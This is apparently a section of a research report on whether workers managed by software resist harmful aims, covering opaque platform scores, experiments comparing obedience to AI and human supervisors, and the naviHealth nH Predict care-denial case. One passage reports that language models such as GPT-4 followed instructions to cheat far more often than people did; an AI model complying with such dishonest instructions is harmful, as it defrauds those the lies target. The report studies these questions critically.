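Ratings on the platform had become inflated, as they had at other marketplaces. Nearly all its freelancers had close to five stars, so clients couldn't use ratings to choose between them. The platform therefore introduced a new score and kept its workings secret. Some freelancers' scores rose at the end of a project, while others' fell after projects that seemed to have gone well. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't tell why, and the platform offered no appeal. Rahman explains in *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021) that people who thought they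 had worked out the formula could rarely confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or had treated somebody else differently.

Freelancers' reactions depended on whether their score had dropped and how much they relied on the platform for work. Those who relied on it and had seen their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately, at the risk of suspension. Those who didn't rely on it looked for work elsewhere, though no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Both responses cost the platform money, so secrecy did not clearly benefit the company either.

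Hiding a score's criteria makes it harder to game but also harder to criticise. Suppose a platform's formula rewards freelancers who agree to everything a client asks, including work that misleads the client's customers. If the platform published the formula, some freelancers would exploit it and others might object. When the formula is secret, an honest freelancer whose score has dropped doesn't know whether she lost points for turning down a dishonest job, for replying late or for nothing she did. She may start turning down fewer jobs because that seems safer.

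An employer could reduce this conflict by publishing what the score is for and which kinds of conduct can lower it, but not the exact weights. Workers could then object to the aim even if they couldn't calculate their own score. However, only an outside auditor could check whether the formula matched the stated aim.

### When only deviation needs a reason

Drivers and freelancers can decline an offer, but salaried workers can face pressure from colleagues to follow software. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people whose work the systems directed or constrained (two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst).

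All five described a system whose output people were expected to follow. Someone visited the chain once a week to check that the crew was following the software's assignments. The recruiting director's system only made recommendations, but his team treated them as the starting point, and he said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

This could suppress objections without anyone forbidding them. Suppose a manager doubts ten of the software's recommendations a week, and explaining each departure takes her twenty minutes and is somewhat embarrassing. She will probably object only to the one or two that seem worst. The company will then record that she accepted at least eight of the ten, and her superiors may take this as evidence that the system is nearly always right.

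The crew members were less obedient than the recruiting director. One said that after each round of nagging they followed the system for a while, then went back to doing what they liked. The supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system "don't care" and break everything for everyone else. He has a point, because when many people's tasks depend on each other, an override can harm co-workers who had no part in the decision. A conscientious worker may therefore follow a bad instruction for their sake.

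Crew members also had trouble telling whether the assignments were fair. One wondered why the software always put the same colleague at the bar, but he talked with managers and co-workers less than before, so he had fewer chances to ask. Having fewer conversations also gave workers less chance to share what they had noticed and perhaps work out what the system was doing.

The bank employees are the most relevant case for this report because the people at risk were customers. Their software approved or refused loans, and they had to explain its decisions. Two branch managers described refusals that seemed to ignore the cause of a bankruptcy, such as a medical crisis or a natural disaster. The managers noticed the problem on their customers' behalf, which is the first of the three capacities that make up independent judgment. They largely lacked the other two, because the system gave them little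 means of adding the missing facts or changing the result.

We can't tell from these interviews whether the software was wrong about those customers. Someone who went bankrupt through bad luck may still be a poor risk, and a banker facing an unhappy customer isn't neutral. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers or the people who designed the systems. They acknowledge that each role of AI in their sample appeared mainly in one line of work, so they can't say whether bankers and crew members differ because of the software or because of the job. The interviews took place in the participants' workplaces, which may have made some of them careful about what they said. The interviews come from the same sessions as a design study published in 2024, so the "managers" are scheduling and recommendation tools, not the AI agents of 2026.

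### Acting together

A driver who declines a cheap trip alone leaves it for the next driver, but if enough drivers log off at once, the software registers a shortage and raises the fare. Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson documented this tactic at Uber. According to Warwick Business School's *Uber drivers found to be fighting back against their algorithmic management*, they interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from an online forum, where one driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." PBS's *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* reported the study in August 2017.

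Forum posts show that drivers urged each other to log off, but not how many did or how much fares rose as a result. Each driver also has an obvious temptation to cheat by staying online, since she gets the expensive trips to herself while the others are off. To find out how often the tactic worked, a researcher would need the platform's records of what passengers paid and who was online each minute.

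The tactic also depends on a pay rule that the company can change. Uber has separated drivers' pay from fares in Britain, so a log-off there might raise fares without benefiting drivers.

Drivers can use a log-off only to seek more money, because it changes a number that the pricing software uses, and the software responds in the same way whatever the drivers' reasons. Strikers can make demands about anything, including harm to customers, and a person has to answer them. But strikes need organisation. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action among the warehouse workers they studied, and suggest that individual productivity scores and Amazon's opposition to unions may explain it. Workers at Amazon's German warehouses have gone on strike, however, and Cheon and Erickson cite a 2019 study by Sabrina Apicella and Helmut Hildebrandt of why workers there joined or stayed out.

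The warehouse workers seldom had time to talk on shift, so they learned how the tracking worked from strangers on online forums. Workers can easily share tricks on forums because each person can use a trick alone, but coordinating a refusal is harder when members work in different buildings and don't know each other's names.

Pooling data can give workers more reliable information than rumour. The 2025 audit of Uber gave 258 British drivers evidence that their hourly pay had fallen, and the campaign group that requested their data has since taken the company to court in Amsterdam. Publicity brought a faster response in China, where Meituan promised riders more time within days of the September 2020 article about dangerous deadlines.

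### Whose interests dissent serves

Workers who resist software are not necessarily protecting anyone else, and some of their methods leave other people worse off:

| What workers did | Who stood to gain | Who might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Logged off together until fares rose | Drivers | Passengers |
| Dropped a long picking route | The picker | A colleague |
| Took clients off the platform | The freelancer | The platform |
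| Pooled pay records for an audit | Drivers | Uber |
| Described dangerous deadlines to a magazine | Riders and other road users | Customers in a hurry |
| Questioned loan refusals | Customers | Possibly the bank |

Most of this dissent concerns the workers' own pay, scores and rest, so it is weak evidence that the same people would resist an objective that harmed only strangers. A driver who outwits the app for an extra £5 might use the same skill to protect a passenger, or might not think of it. The Chinese riders may have had mixed motives, since a rider who jumps a red light endangers himself as well as pedestrians. The branch managers at the bank had the least to gain personally, although a better explanation for angry customers would have made their own day easier. Staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing care for insurers, objected on behalf of patients, and their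 case should be described in full alongside other reports from inside harmful systems.

Researchers mostly haven't asked workers about objections on others' behalf, so this list doesn't show that such objections are rare. Cameron asked drivers why they had started, what a typical day was like and how they dealt with customers and the app. Cheon asked about technology, productivity measures and company policy, and Lee and colleagues asked about benefits, drawbacks and workarounds. A worker who had once refused a job to protect a stranger could have mentioned it, but none of the questions these researchers describe asked about such refusals.

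The samples are also too small to detect uncommon behaviour reliably. Suppose one worker in fifty has refused an instruction for the sake of a customer. A random sample of 16 workers would have a 72% chance (0.98^16) of including none of them, and a random sample of 63 would have a 28% chance. These samples aren't random, and workers who broke the rules may prefer not to say so, which makes a lack of such reports even less informative. A single account proves that something can happen but is almost no evidence of how often it does.

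Platform records could help show how freelancers respond to requests to deceive or endanger someone. Kellogg Insight reports that Cameron and Rahman had access to anonymised private messages between freelancers and clients from 2013 and 2014 for a joint study of how gig workers push back against customers. A researcher could search such messages for these requests, count how many freelancers refused and note the reasons they gave. The messages were written at the time, so they don't depend on memory, and they include people who later quit. They would not identify freelancers who disliked a request but never replied.

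### Unethical requests from a human boss

For comparison, some research has asked people about human supervisors. For *Defiance, Compliance, or Somewhere in Between*, Steele, Spector and colleagues (2024) asked employed people on an online panel to describe, anonymously and in their own words, a supervisor asking for something unethical. They collected 110 stories and sorted them by the kind of request and the reasons people gave for their response. According to Spector's summary, *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions*, roughly a third complied, a third refused and a third complied only in part. The requests included forging patient records to inflate an insurance bill and charging customers for things they hadn't received.

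Those proportions are not a rate of refusal at work, because each person chose which incident to describe and may have preferred one in which they stood up to the boss. More importantly, the survey asked about an unethical request, so it could not capture requests that people carried out without seeing anything wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Price Leaders Pay for Cutting Ethical Corners* points out that people differ in how they recognise moral considerations, and that some find ways to regard questionable conduct as defensible. The three thirds therefore describe what happens after somebody has noticed a problem. Software that hands out work in small pieces, or hides what a score rewards, may prevent many people from noticing one.

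The reasons people gave are more useful than the proportions. Steele and colleagues found that people who complied tended to mention personal relationships, while those who refused tended to mention their values. A worker has no friendship with a scheduling program, so in this respect the program might be easier to defy than a likeable boss. But people also said they felt able to refuse when they knew higher management would back them, and a freelancer with no route of appeal doesn't have that support.

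Software may also remove the chance to compromise. One respondent, a teacher, had a supervisor who wanted a student to get a passing grade so that he would stay eligible for sport. The teacher offered to let the student make up the missing work instead. That compromise needed a supervisor who could listen to an alternative and agree to it. The branch managers who thought a refused borrower deserved another look had only a refusal on a screen and a customer waiting for them to explain it.

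## Controlled experiments on obeying a machine

Experiments can test whether a program is easier to defy than a likeable boss, because researchers can give everyone the same instruction and change only who it comes from. Interviews can't settle this, since people who work under software and people who work under managers mostly do different jobs. In one experiment, people obeyed a pointless rule as often when it came from ChatGPT as when it came from a person. Another team tested unethical instructions and found that people obeyed an AI supervisor less often than a human one.

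### A pointless rule

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) paid 977 Americans from the online research platform Prolific to play a short game. Twenty coins worth 10 cents each appear on the screen, and one vanishes every second. The player can press a stop button at any moment and keep the remaining coins. The instructions include a rule to press the button only after a minus sign on the screen has turned into a plus.

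The sign changes after 12 seconds, though players don't know this in advance. Someone who presses at once keeps $2, and someone who obeys keeps 80 cents at most. Nobody enforces the rule or benefits from it. Breaking it doesn't save time, because the player has to wait out the remaining seconds anyway. Players must answer questions about the payoffs correctly before they start, so they know that waiting will cost them money.

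Suri and colleagues told about half the players that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest that another Prolific user had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% obeyed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. The researchers had predicted more obedience to the human. With just under 500 people in each group, they could have missed a true gap of about five percentage points, but their test ruled out a gap of more than 6.7 points.

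Players in this game lack the two most ordinary reasons to obey, since obeying earns them nothing and helps nobody. The remaining reasons are respect for rules as such and a wish to do what other people expect. To separate these, the researchers also asked players what they would do if various shares of the other players disapproved of breaking the rule, and some of the players' bonuses depended on the answers. In the ChatGPT group, 35% chose to obey however few people disapproved. Overall, 44% chose to obey if hardly anyone disapproved and 74% if nearly everyone did. An AI employer may therefore not need much standing of its own if each worker believes that the others expect her to comply.

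Players felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow Prolific user, at 3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale. Those who felt closer to the rule setter, whether human or ChatGPT, gave more obedient answers when asked what they would do. In the game itself, they obeyed four or five percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust in AI and general attitudes towards it did not predict obedience.

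The experiment is weak evidence that people accept an AI as an authority. The researchers wrote the rule, then asked ChatGPT in 100 separate chats whether it would impose it, and it agreed in 45. (Of 291 Prolific users who had faced the same choice, 28% agreed.) Every player read the rule in instructions from a research team, so many may have been obeying the researchers whichever name they saw. Similarly, in earlier work by Suri and colleagues, compliance hardly changed whether the rule came from an experimenter, a political ally or a political opponent. People seem to follow a written rule fairly often regardless of the name attached to it.

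Obeying also cost players little. The researchers paid each player's bonus on one of four tasks, picked at random, so if the four were equally likely, giving up $1.20 by waiting cost a player 30 cents on average.

### Unethical instructions, and good ones

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI than when it was a human. The difference remained in the last experiment, which put participants' money at stake. It also varied with participants' characteristics, including their age and general tendency to comply without dissent.

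Lanz and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived mind, or how far people think something can reason, plan or feel. Participants saw less mind in the AI supervisor, and in the first experiment this helped explain why they followed it less. But an AI and a human differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested the explanation better by also comparing two AI supervisors that differed in apparent mind, and then two human ones.

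This result suggests that people would be less likely to do wrong at a machine's request than at a person's, but they may also ignore a machine's request to do good. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, asked Chinese participants to imagine a job in which a supervisor, either a named manager or a named algorithm, recommended a good deed. Participants said what they planned to do before and after the recommendation. The score is the share of the gap between their first plan and the recommendation that they closed. Someone who planned 100 hours of volunteering, read a recommendation of 416 and settled on 258 would score 0.5.

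| Recommendation | Score, human supervisor | Score, AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 416 hours a year for the environment | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walk 14,000 steps a day for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Give 5,600 yuan to a team member in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Give 5,600 yuan towards a colleague's child's surgery | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Volunteer 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

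The human supervisor did better every time, but participants only said what they would do in an imaginary job. The first gap was barely statistically significant, and no longer significant at the usual threshold once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI.

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation other than perceived mind. They think people follow a human supervisor's advice partly because they fear the supervisor will think badly of them. In one experiment they told some participants that the supervisor would judge everything they did, including their response to a disaster appeal, and others that it would judge only their work. When the supervisor would judge the donation, the score was 0.72 for the human supervisor and 0.50 for the AI. When it would judge only the work, there was no clear difference between the two, and participants moved much less overall.

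They also tested whether perceived mind explained the gap. Participants saw far more mind in the human, but this did not account for the gap as a whole. Only the supervisor's apparent ability to think, plan and communicate helped to explain it, and communication contributed most. The two explanations may be closer than they look, because a supervisor with no mind can't think badly of anyone. But they suggest different remedies for an employer whose workers ignore its software. The employer could make the software seem cleverer, or make workers feel that it is judging them.

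A small change of manner also helped. For the children's home, the researchers wrote a second version of the AI supervisor, called Archie, that introduced itself in the first person. Archie scored 0.62, compared with 0.42 for the plain algorithm and 0.72 for the human, so a name and a friendly greeting closed two-thirds of the gap. Nobody in these experiments tested Archie with a harmful request. But if fear of judgement explains how people respond to both kinds of request, the resistance that Lanz and colleagues found may be easy for an AI to overcome.

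### A stranger and a boss

The results for the coins game and the unethical instructions may differ partly because the rule about the coins was harmless. A harmful request gives people a reason to consider who is asking, which they may not bother to do when the request is harmless. But this can't explain why people also ignored an AI's advice to give to charity.

The experiments also compared the AI with different kinds of people. In the coins game the human was an anonymous stranger with no power over the player, while in the other experiments the human was a supervisor. The supervisor's standing could explain why the AI matched the human only in the coins game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people will do something questionable when a stranger suggests it, that a boss's standing adds 20 points, and that an AI has no such standing. The AI would then get the same 40% as the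 stranger and fall 20 points short of the boss. This explanation also fits the disaster appeal, where the human lost the advantage once the supervisor was no longer going to judge the donation.

A single experiment could test this by having a stranger, a human supervisor and an AI supervisor each make a harmless request and a harmful one. If human bosses have special authority, people should comply with the AI and the stranger equally often on both requests. If people are especially wary of machines in moral matters, they should comply with the AI less often than with the stranger, but only when the request is harmful.

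If the first account is right, working for an AI would remove one pressure to do wrong, the wish to keep a boss's approval. Workers would still feel pressure from their pay, the habit of following written rules and the sense that everyone else is following them.

### Cheating on someone else's behalf

In another set of experiments, some people instructed others to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, 2025), some participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report the results of die rolls for them. Higher reported rolls earned more money. Other participants served as the agents and could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing meant giving up money.

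Nearly all the agents followed instructions to report honestly. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and the language model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, people complied with such instructions 26% of the time and GPT-4 61% of the time. Human agents who refused often reported honestly instead.

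This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people will turn down money to avoid serving a dishonest aim. But one instruction asked the agent to "please cheat for the maximum", and few employers are that explicit. The experiment therefore tests whether people refuse a plainly dishonest request, but not whether they would notice a less obvious one. Agents asked to cheat only a little behaved much less consistently, which Köbis and colleagues suggest may be because those instructions were more ambiguous. The lies also took money from a research budget, and people might refuse more often if the victim were less remote, such as a pensioner.

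An employer who needs only one person to agree can succeed even if most people refuse. If each of three workers has a 42% chance of complying and they decide independently, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%. If the task needs all three, the chance that they all comply is only 0.42³, or about 7%. A plan that many people must knowingly carry out is therefore much more likely to fail than one that a willing person can finish alone.

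The models' results matter here mainly because an employer might give the work to software when people refuse, which is part of the question of AI-run organisations. The researchers found similar compliance in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Rahwan told Scientific American that the models sometimes struggled with instructions to cheat partially, and behaved more dishonestly than people did. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would do, though there is less reason to think that people have changed.

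The same project found that people cheated more when they could have a machine do it for them. Of those who reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. The share fell to about 75% among people who wrote explicit rules for a machine, and to around half among those who chose which past player's behaviour the machine should learn from. Among participants who only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", it was between 12% and 16%.

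Setting the dial is much like using an incentive system as a manager. She chooses profit per trip as the goal, and the software works out the offers without anyone telling it to exploit drivers. A manager who would never cheat a driver in person might still choose a setting that does. The dial may exaggerate people's dishonesty, since someone who turned it towards profit may not have thought through what the machine would then report. But a manager who hasn't thought through a setting can do as much harm as one who means to cheat.

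People also cheat more when a machine advises it, according to an experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. Participants read advice written by a person or an algorithm before deciding whether to lie for money. The result is compatible with the finding that people resist unethical instructions from an AI, because here the participants themselves profited from lying. Advice to do something tempting gives people an excuse and lets them put some of the blame on the adviser.

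An incentive system works more like the adviser than like the supervisor. It offers the call-centre worker a bonus for keeping callers subscribed, without ordering her to mislead anyone, and she finds out for herself that confused callers are the easiest to keep. People who would refuse a machine's order to mislead a pensioner might still drift into doing so for the bonus.

### Writing for a machine that grades

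Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, come closest to testing whether people care less about doing a job well when a machine is in charge, a question the economic model of measured work and unpaid care left open. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, and told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a person would. A caption earned $1 if it ranked in the top 30% for that picture. Each grader awarded the same number of bonuses, so nobody had a reason to slack off in the hope of a lenient grader.

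Afterwards, both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, whichever grader its writer had expected:

| Average per caption | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

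People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time. ChatGPT gave these captions lower grades, while the students graded them 0.10 points higher. Almog and colleagues argue that the students' grades mostly reflect length. They estimate that an extra 100 characters raised a student's grade by about one point, so the 22 extra characters in these captions should have raised it by 0.22. The captions therefore scored about 0.12 points lower with students than their length would predict. For ChatGPT's grades, which rose by half a point per 100 characters, the same calculation gives a shortfall of about 0.38.

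So quality was lower at a given length, but that may not be the right comparison. In the students' judgment, either group would have served an employer who wants good captions about equally well. Adjusting for length is also technically flawed because the choice of grader affected length. A 250-character caption was ordinary in the ChatGPT group but fairly long in the other, so comparing captions of that length may mean comparing average writers with unusually keen ones.

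The difference in pasting could come from a few people. Pasted text is the researchers' main sign that a writer used an outside tool, such as a chatbot. The gap equals 9.7% of the captions written by 105 people, so ten people who pasted every caption could produce it. In the whole study, 26 people pasted text in at least 18 of their 20 captions. Pasting also explains why the ChatGPT group was quicker, since the difference in time disappears when the researchers compare only pasted captions with each other, or only typed ones.

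A small survey result may be the most relevant to conscience. Participants rated how happy a high score from their grader made them, regardless of what it paid. Those with a human grader averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those graded by ChatGPT averaged 4.09. The researchers suggest that approval from a person is a reward in itself. If m, the value that a worker places on unpaid care, comes partly from the hope that somebody will appreciate the work, m should fall when nobody will read it.

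If workers only took less care, that would do little to obstruct an AI with a harmful aim. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's caption to save effort would presumably do so whether the captions were for a children's book or a fraud. They also have less reason to look closely at the picture, so they may be less likely to notice anything wrong with it.

Employers may accept some loss of care because machine grading is cheap. In this experiment it cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the three students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each.

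### Accepting a bad result

A worker is more likely to report a problem if she thinks she has been wronged, and software can make her less likely to think so. *For Me or Against Me?* describes six experiments, some with working adults in the United States, on how people react to decisions by an AI or a human manager. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026), participants thought decisions in their favour were fair whoever made them, but thought decisions against them were fairer if they came from an AI. They were also more willing to accept unfavourable decisions from an AI and carry on working productively.

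The likely reason is that people think software is impartial. A driver who loses a shift to a colleague may suspect a manager of favouritism but assume that a program's decision was justified. The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often replicate human biases. If that works outside the laboratory, a union could use a leaflet to make workers more sceptical of software, although they would still not know which decisions are wrong.

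People don't always give software this benefit of the doubt. Almog and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lillio Mok, Sasha Nanda and Ashton Anderson in which people saw algorithmic assessments as less fair and trustworthy than identical human ones. The call-centre staff who saw their scores drop without explanation weren't inclined to trust the software either. People probably learn more from months of unexplained scores than from a one-paragraph scenario.

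Human managers can also punish people for overriding a machine. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Some participants made decisions with an AI recommendation, and others acted as managers who awarded them bonuses. Managers often paid less to participants who had departed from the recommendation, even when doing so had produced a better outcome. The decision-makers learned to follow the AI for fear of the consequences.

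The recruiting director who felt that departing from the software was the choice "that needs defending" was apparently right to worry. In this experiment, compliance with the AI didn't depend on its having a mind or anyone's respect, because a human manager enforced its advice. In the coins game and the scenarios with imagined supervisors, nobody stood between the participant and the machine. In an ordinary company somebody usually does, so experiments that compare human and AI authority without such a manager could understate how much people defer to software.

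### With a job to lose

Disobedience paid in the coins game, but at work it usually carries a penalty, which can be much larger than a lost bonus on a die roll. The captioning experiment lasted 75 minutes on average and the coins study about 16, and participants who refused still collected the fee for taking part. People with rent to pay would probably refuse less often than the agents who wouldn't cheat. But the harm in these games was trivial, and people might refuse more often if obeying could injure a customer. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Many of the people in Spector's survey had refused a real supervisor, so refusal does happen outside the laboratory.

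The other weakness is that the AI often does very little. In the coins game, ChatGPT only agreed to a rule. The algorithm that recommended volunteering sent one email. A capable AI manager could answer a worker's objections, remember what had persuaded her last time and offer her a milder version of the task. Its arguments might wear her down, or they might reveal more about its goals than a terse instruction.

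Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, an early language model, to build a working manager that gave people instructions, feedback and pay, showing that experiments can come closer to real management by software. They measured status rather than obedience. Across five studies, people thought that having an algorithm as a manager lowers a worker's status because it suggests that the work is simple. If people with better options avoid such jobs for that reason, an AI employer could end up with the workers who are least able to say no.

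Suri and colleagues propose several extensions of their experiment, including rules with moral weight, repeated dealings with the same AI and a chance to contest its decisions. A stronger study would combine these with a real job. Researchers could hire people for a month of customer-service work and randomly assign them to a human or AI manager, with later shifts depending on the manager's rating. In the third week, the manager would try to get workers to mislead customers, asking some bluntly and giving others only a bonus that made it worthwhile. The researchers would intercept the messages before they reached anyone.

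Such a study would have to deceive its workers for a while, and an ethics board might well object. But it could follow a worker from noticing the problem to refusing and then to telling someone. Neither the players who watched their coins disappear nor the agents who refused to cheat had anyone to tell.

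## Case reports: workers inside harmful systems

Some staff at naviHealth, which manages nursing care for American insurers, believed that a target based on software predictions was ending care for people who were still seriously ill. Unlike the people in those experiments, they had supervisors they could complain to. When that didn't work, they talked to reporters. Casey Ross and Bob Herman told their story in four 2023 articles for the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

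### A target based on a prediction

Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of them have chosen a Medicare Advantage plan, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per person. The insurer therefore keeps more of that money when a patient leaves a nursing home early.

naviHealth's program, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients, and predicts a discharge date. In 2019 it predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

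There are good reasons to predict when a patient will recover. Some nursing homes had for years kept patients longer than necessary because they earned more that way, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the program helped them understand what a patient needed. They objected to managers treating the predicted date as a deadline, which began after UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

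naviHealth's case managers run the program, collect the patient's records and either ask for more time or recommend that payment stop. A company doctor then decides. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the predicted total. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%.

Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, or 459 days in total. A 3% margin gives her nearly 14 extra days, so she could let one patient stay ten days longer to finish a course of antibiotics. With a 1% margin, she has less than five extra days, and the same decision would make her miss the target.

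The 2023 figure also included short stays, where a patient chose to recover at home or soon went back to hospital. This made the target easier to meet than it sounds, but it also meant that a patient who got worse could help a case manager meet it. If one of the 27 went back to hospital after three days, the total would fall by 14 days, leaving enough days within the target for the other patient's antibiotics.

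### What the staff saw and did

Case managers were well placed to notice harm. The ones STAT interviewed were trained therapists who talked to patients and families, and they could compare decisions with Medicare's published rules, which count intravenous treatment as skilled care. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained in internal messages that the company was ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. But case managers didn't always find out what happened to patients after discharge.

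The complaints achieved little. A supervisor admitted that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", told staff to keep documenting their cases, and said that some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated patients. A senior manager later told STAT that the company had not known about these complaints, so they may never have got past the supervisor. Over the next two years, naviHealth made the target stricter.

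Case managers could also resist by asking for longer stays, but those STAT interviewed said most of their requests failed. Their managers asked whether those who kept trying needed retraining. Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, and some won. But one former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. Supervisors also tracked how many appeals each case manager's patients made.

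Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, lost her job at naviHealth in spring 2023. She said the company fired her for missing its performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her case doesn't show that missing the target alone was enough to get someone fired. But other former employees also said that missing the target could lead to discipline, and workers who believe that have a reason to comply even if the company would never discipline them for it.

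The division of work made it easy for everyone to feel that somebody else was responsible. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the decision, but if the complaints were accurate, the doctor might not have read her notes.

UnitedHealth says that medical directors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria, that nH Predict is only a guide to what care a patient may need, and that the company does not encourage staff to use the tool to deny care. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients. Much of this is compatible with what the staff described, because a doctor can make every final decision while a target influences when cases reach the doctor and what the case manager recommends.

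### After the staff spoke out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | UnitedHealth buys naviHealth |
| 2021 | Staff complain internally about denials |
| 2022 | naviHealth sets a margin of 3% |
| 2023 | naviHealth cuts the margin to less than 1% |
| 13 March 2023 | STAT publishes its first article on the algorithm |
| 17 May 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee opens an inquiry |
| 11 July 2023 | STAT reports the staff's objections |
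| 8 November 2023 | naviHealth relaxes its rules on admissions |
| 14 November 2023 | STAT reports the 1% target, and patients' families sue |
| 17 October 2024 | The subcommittee's majority staff publish their report |
| 13 February 2025 | A judge lets part of the lawsuit proceed |
| 9 March 2026 | The court orders UnitedHealth to produce records on staff incentives |

The rules that naviHealth relaxed in November 2023 governed who could start rehabilitation, not how long they could stay. Before then, frontline reviewers could not approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents, or for some patients with dementia or wounds. They had to send these requests to company doctors, who usually refused them, according to staff.

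The company said it changed the rules because of an internal review, not outside scrutiny. Scrutiny is still a plausible cause, because new federal rules on algorithms and a round of audits were both due in January. Regulators had proposed tighter rules for insurers in December 2022, before STAT's first article, so the staff who spoke to reporters were probably not the only reason for the change.

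One employee told STAT anonymously that, after the change, they ignored managers' instruction for reviewers to list their approvals for nursing home residents in a spreadsheet. "I'm not doing it," the employee said. The company's spokesperson said she was unaware of such an instruction.

The Senate inquiry gave the employees' account some support. The majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers for *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). They found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate at another insurer, CVS, stayed fairly stable, so the pandemic alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But these figures can't isolate the effect of the target, because they cover requests to start care, not decisions to end it, and UnitedHealth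 was automating several parts of the process at once.

The lawsuit may reveal more. *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reported that a federal judge had let the families' claims for breach of contract go ahead. These claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the company to produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators from November 2017 onwards, but leaves open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

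UnitedHealth's Optum division, which includes naviHealth, says the suit "has no merit", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In August 2026 the company asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The families' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came too late. The families have until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent other patients. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

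### Labelling images for an unknown client

The naviHealth staff could see the patients they worried about, but the online workers who labelled buildings, trees and other objects in satellite images in late 2017 did not know who wanted the labels. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google had sent the images to CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), a platform that splits large jobs into tiny tasks for people around the world. Google was using the labels for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. Such platforms pay some workers as little as $1 an hour.

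Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said customers could choose to show their names but mostly stayed anonymous.

People disagree about whether the work did any harm. Google told Fortune (2018) that its technology "flags images for human review" and was for "non-offensive uses only". Better labels might stop an analyst from mistaking a family's car for a military truck, or they might help the military carry out more strikes. However conscientious the labellers were, they could not weigh these possibilities, because they did not know the purpose of the work and could not infer it from the task. Labelling a tree is the same task whether the client is making a map, a driverless car or a drone.

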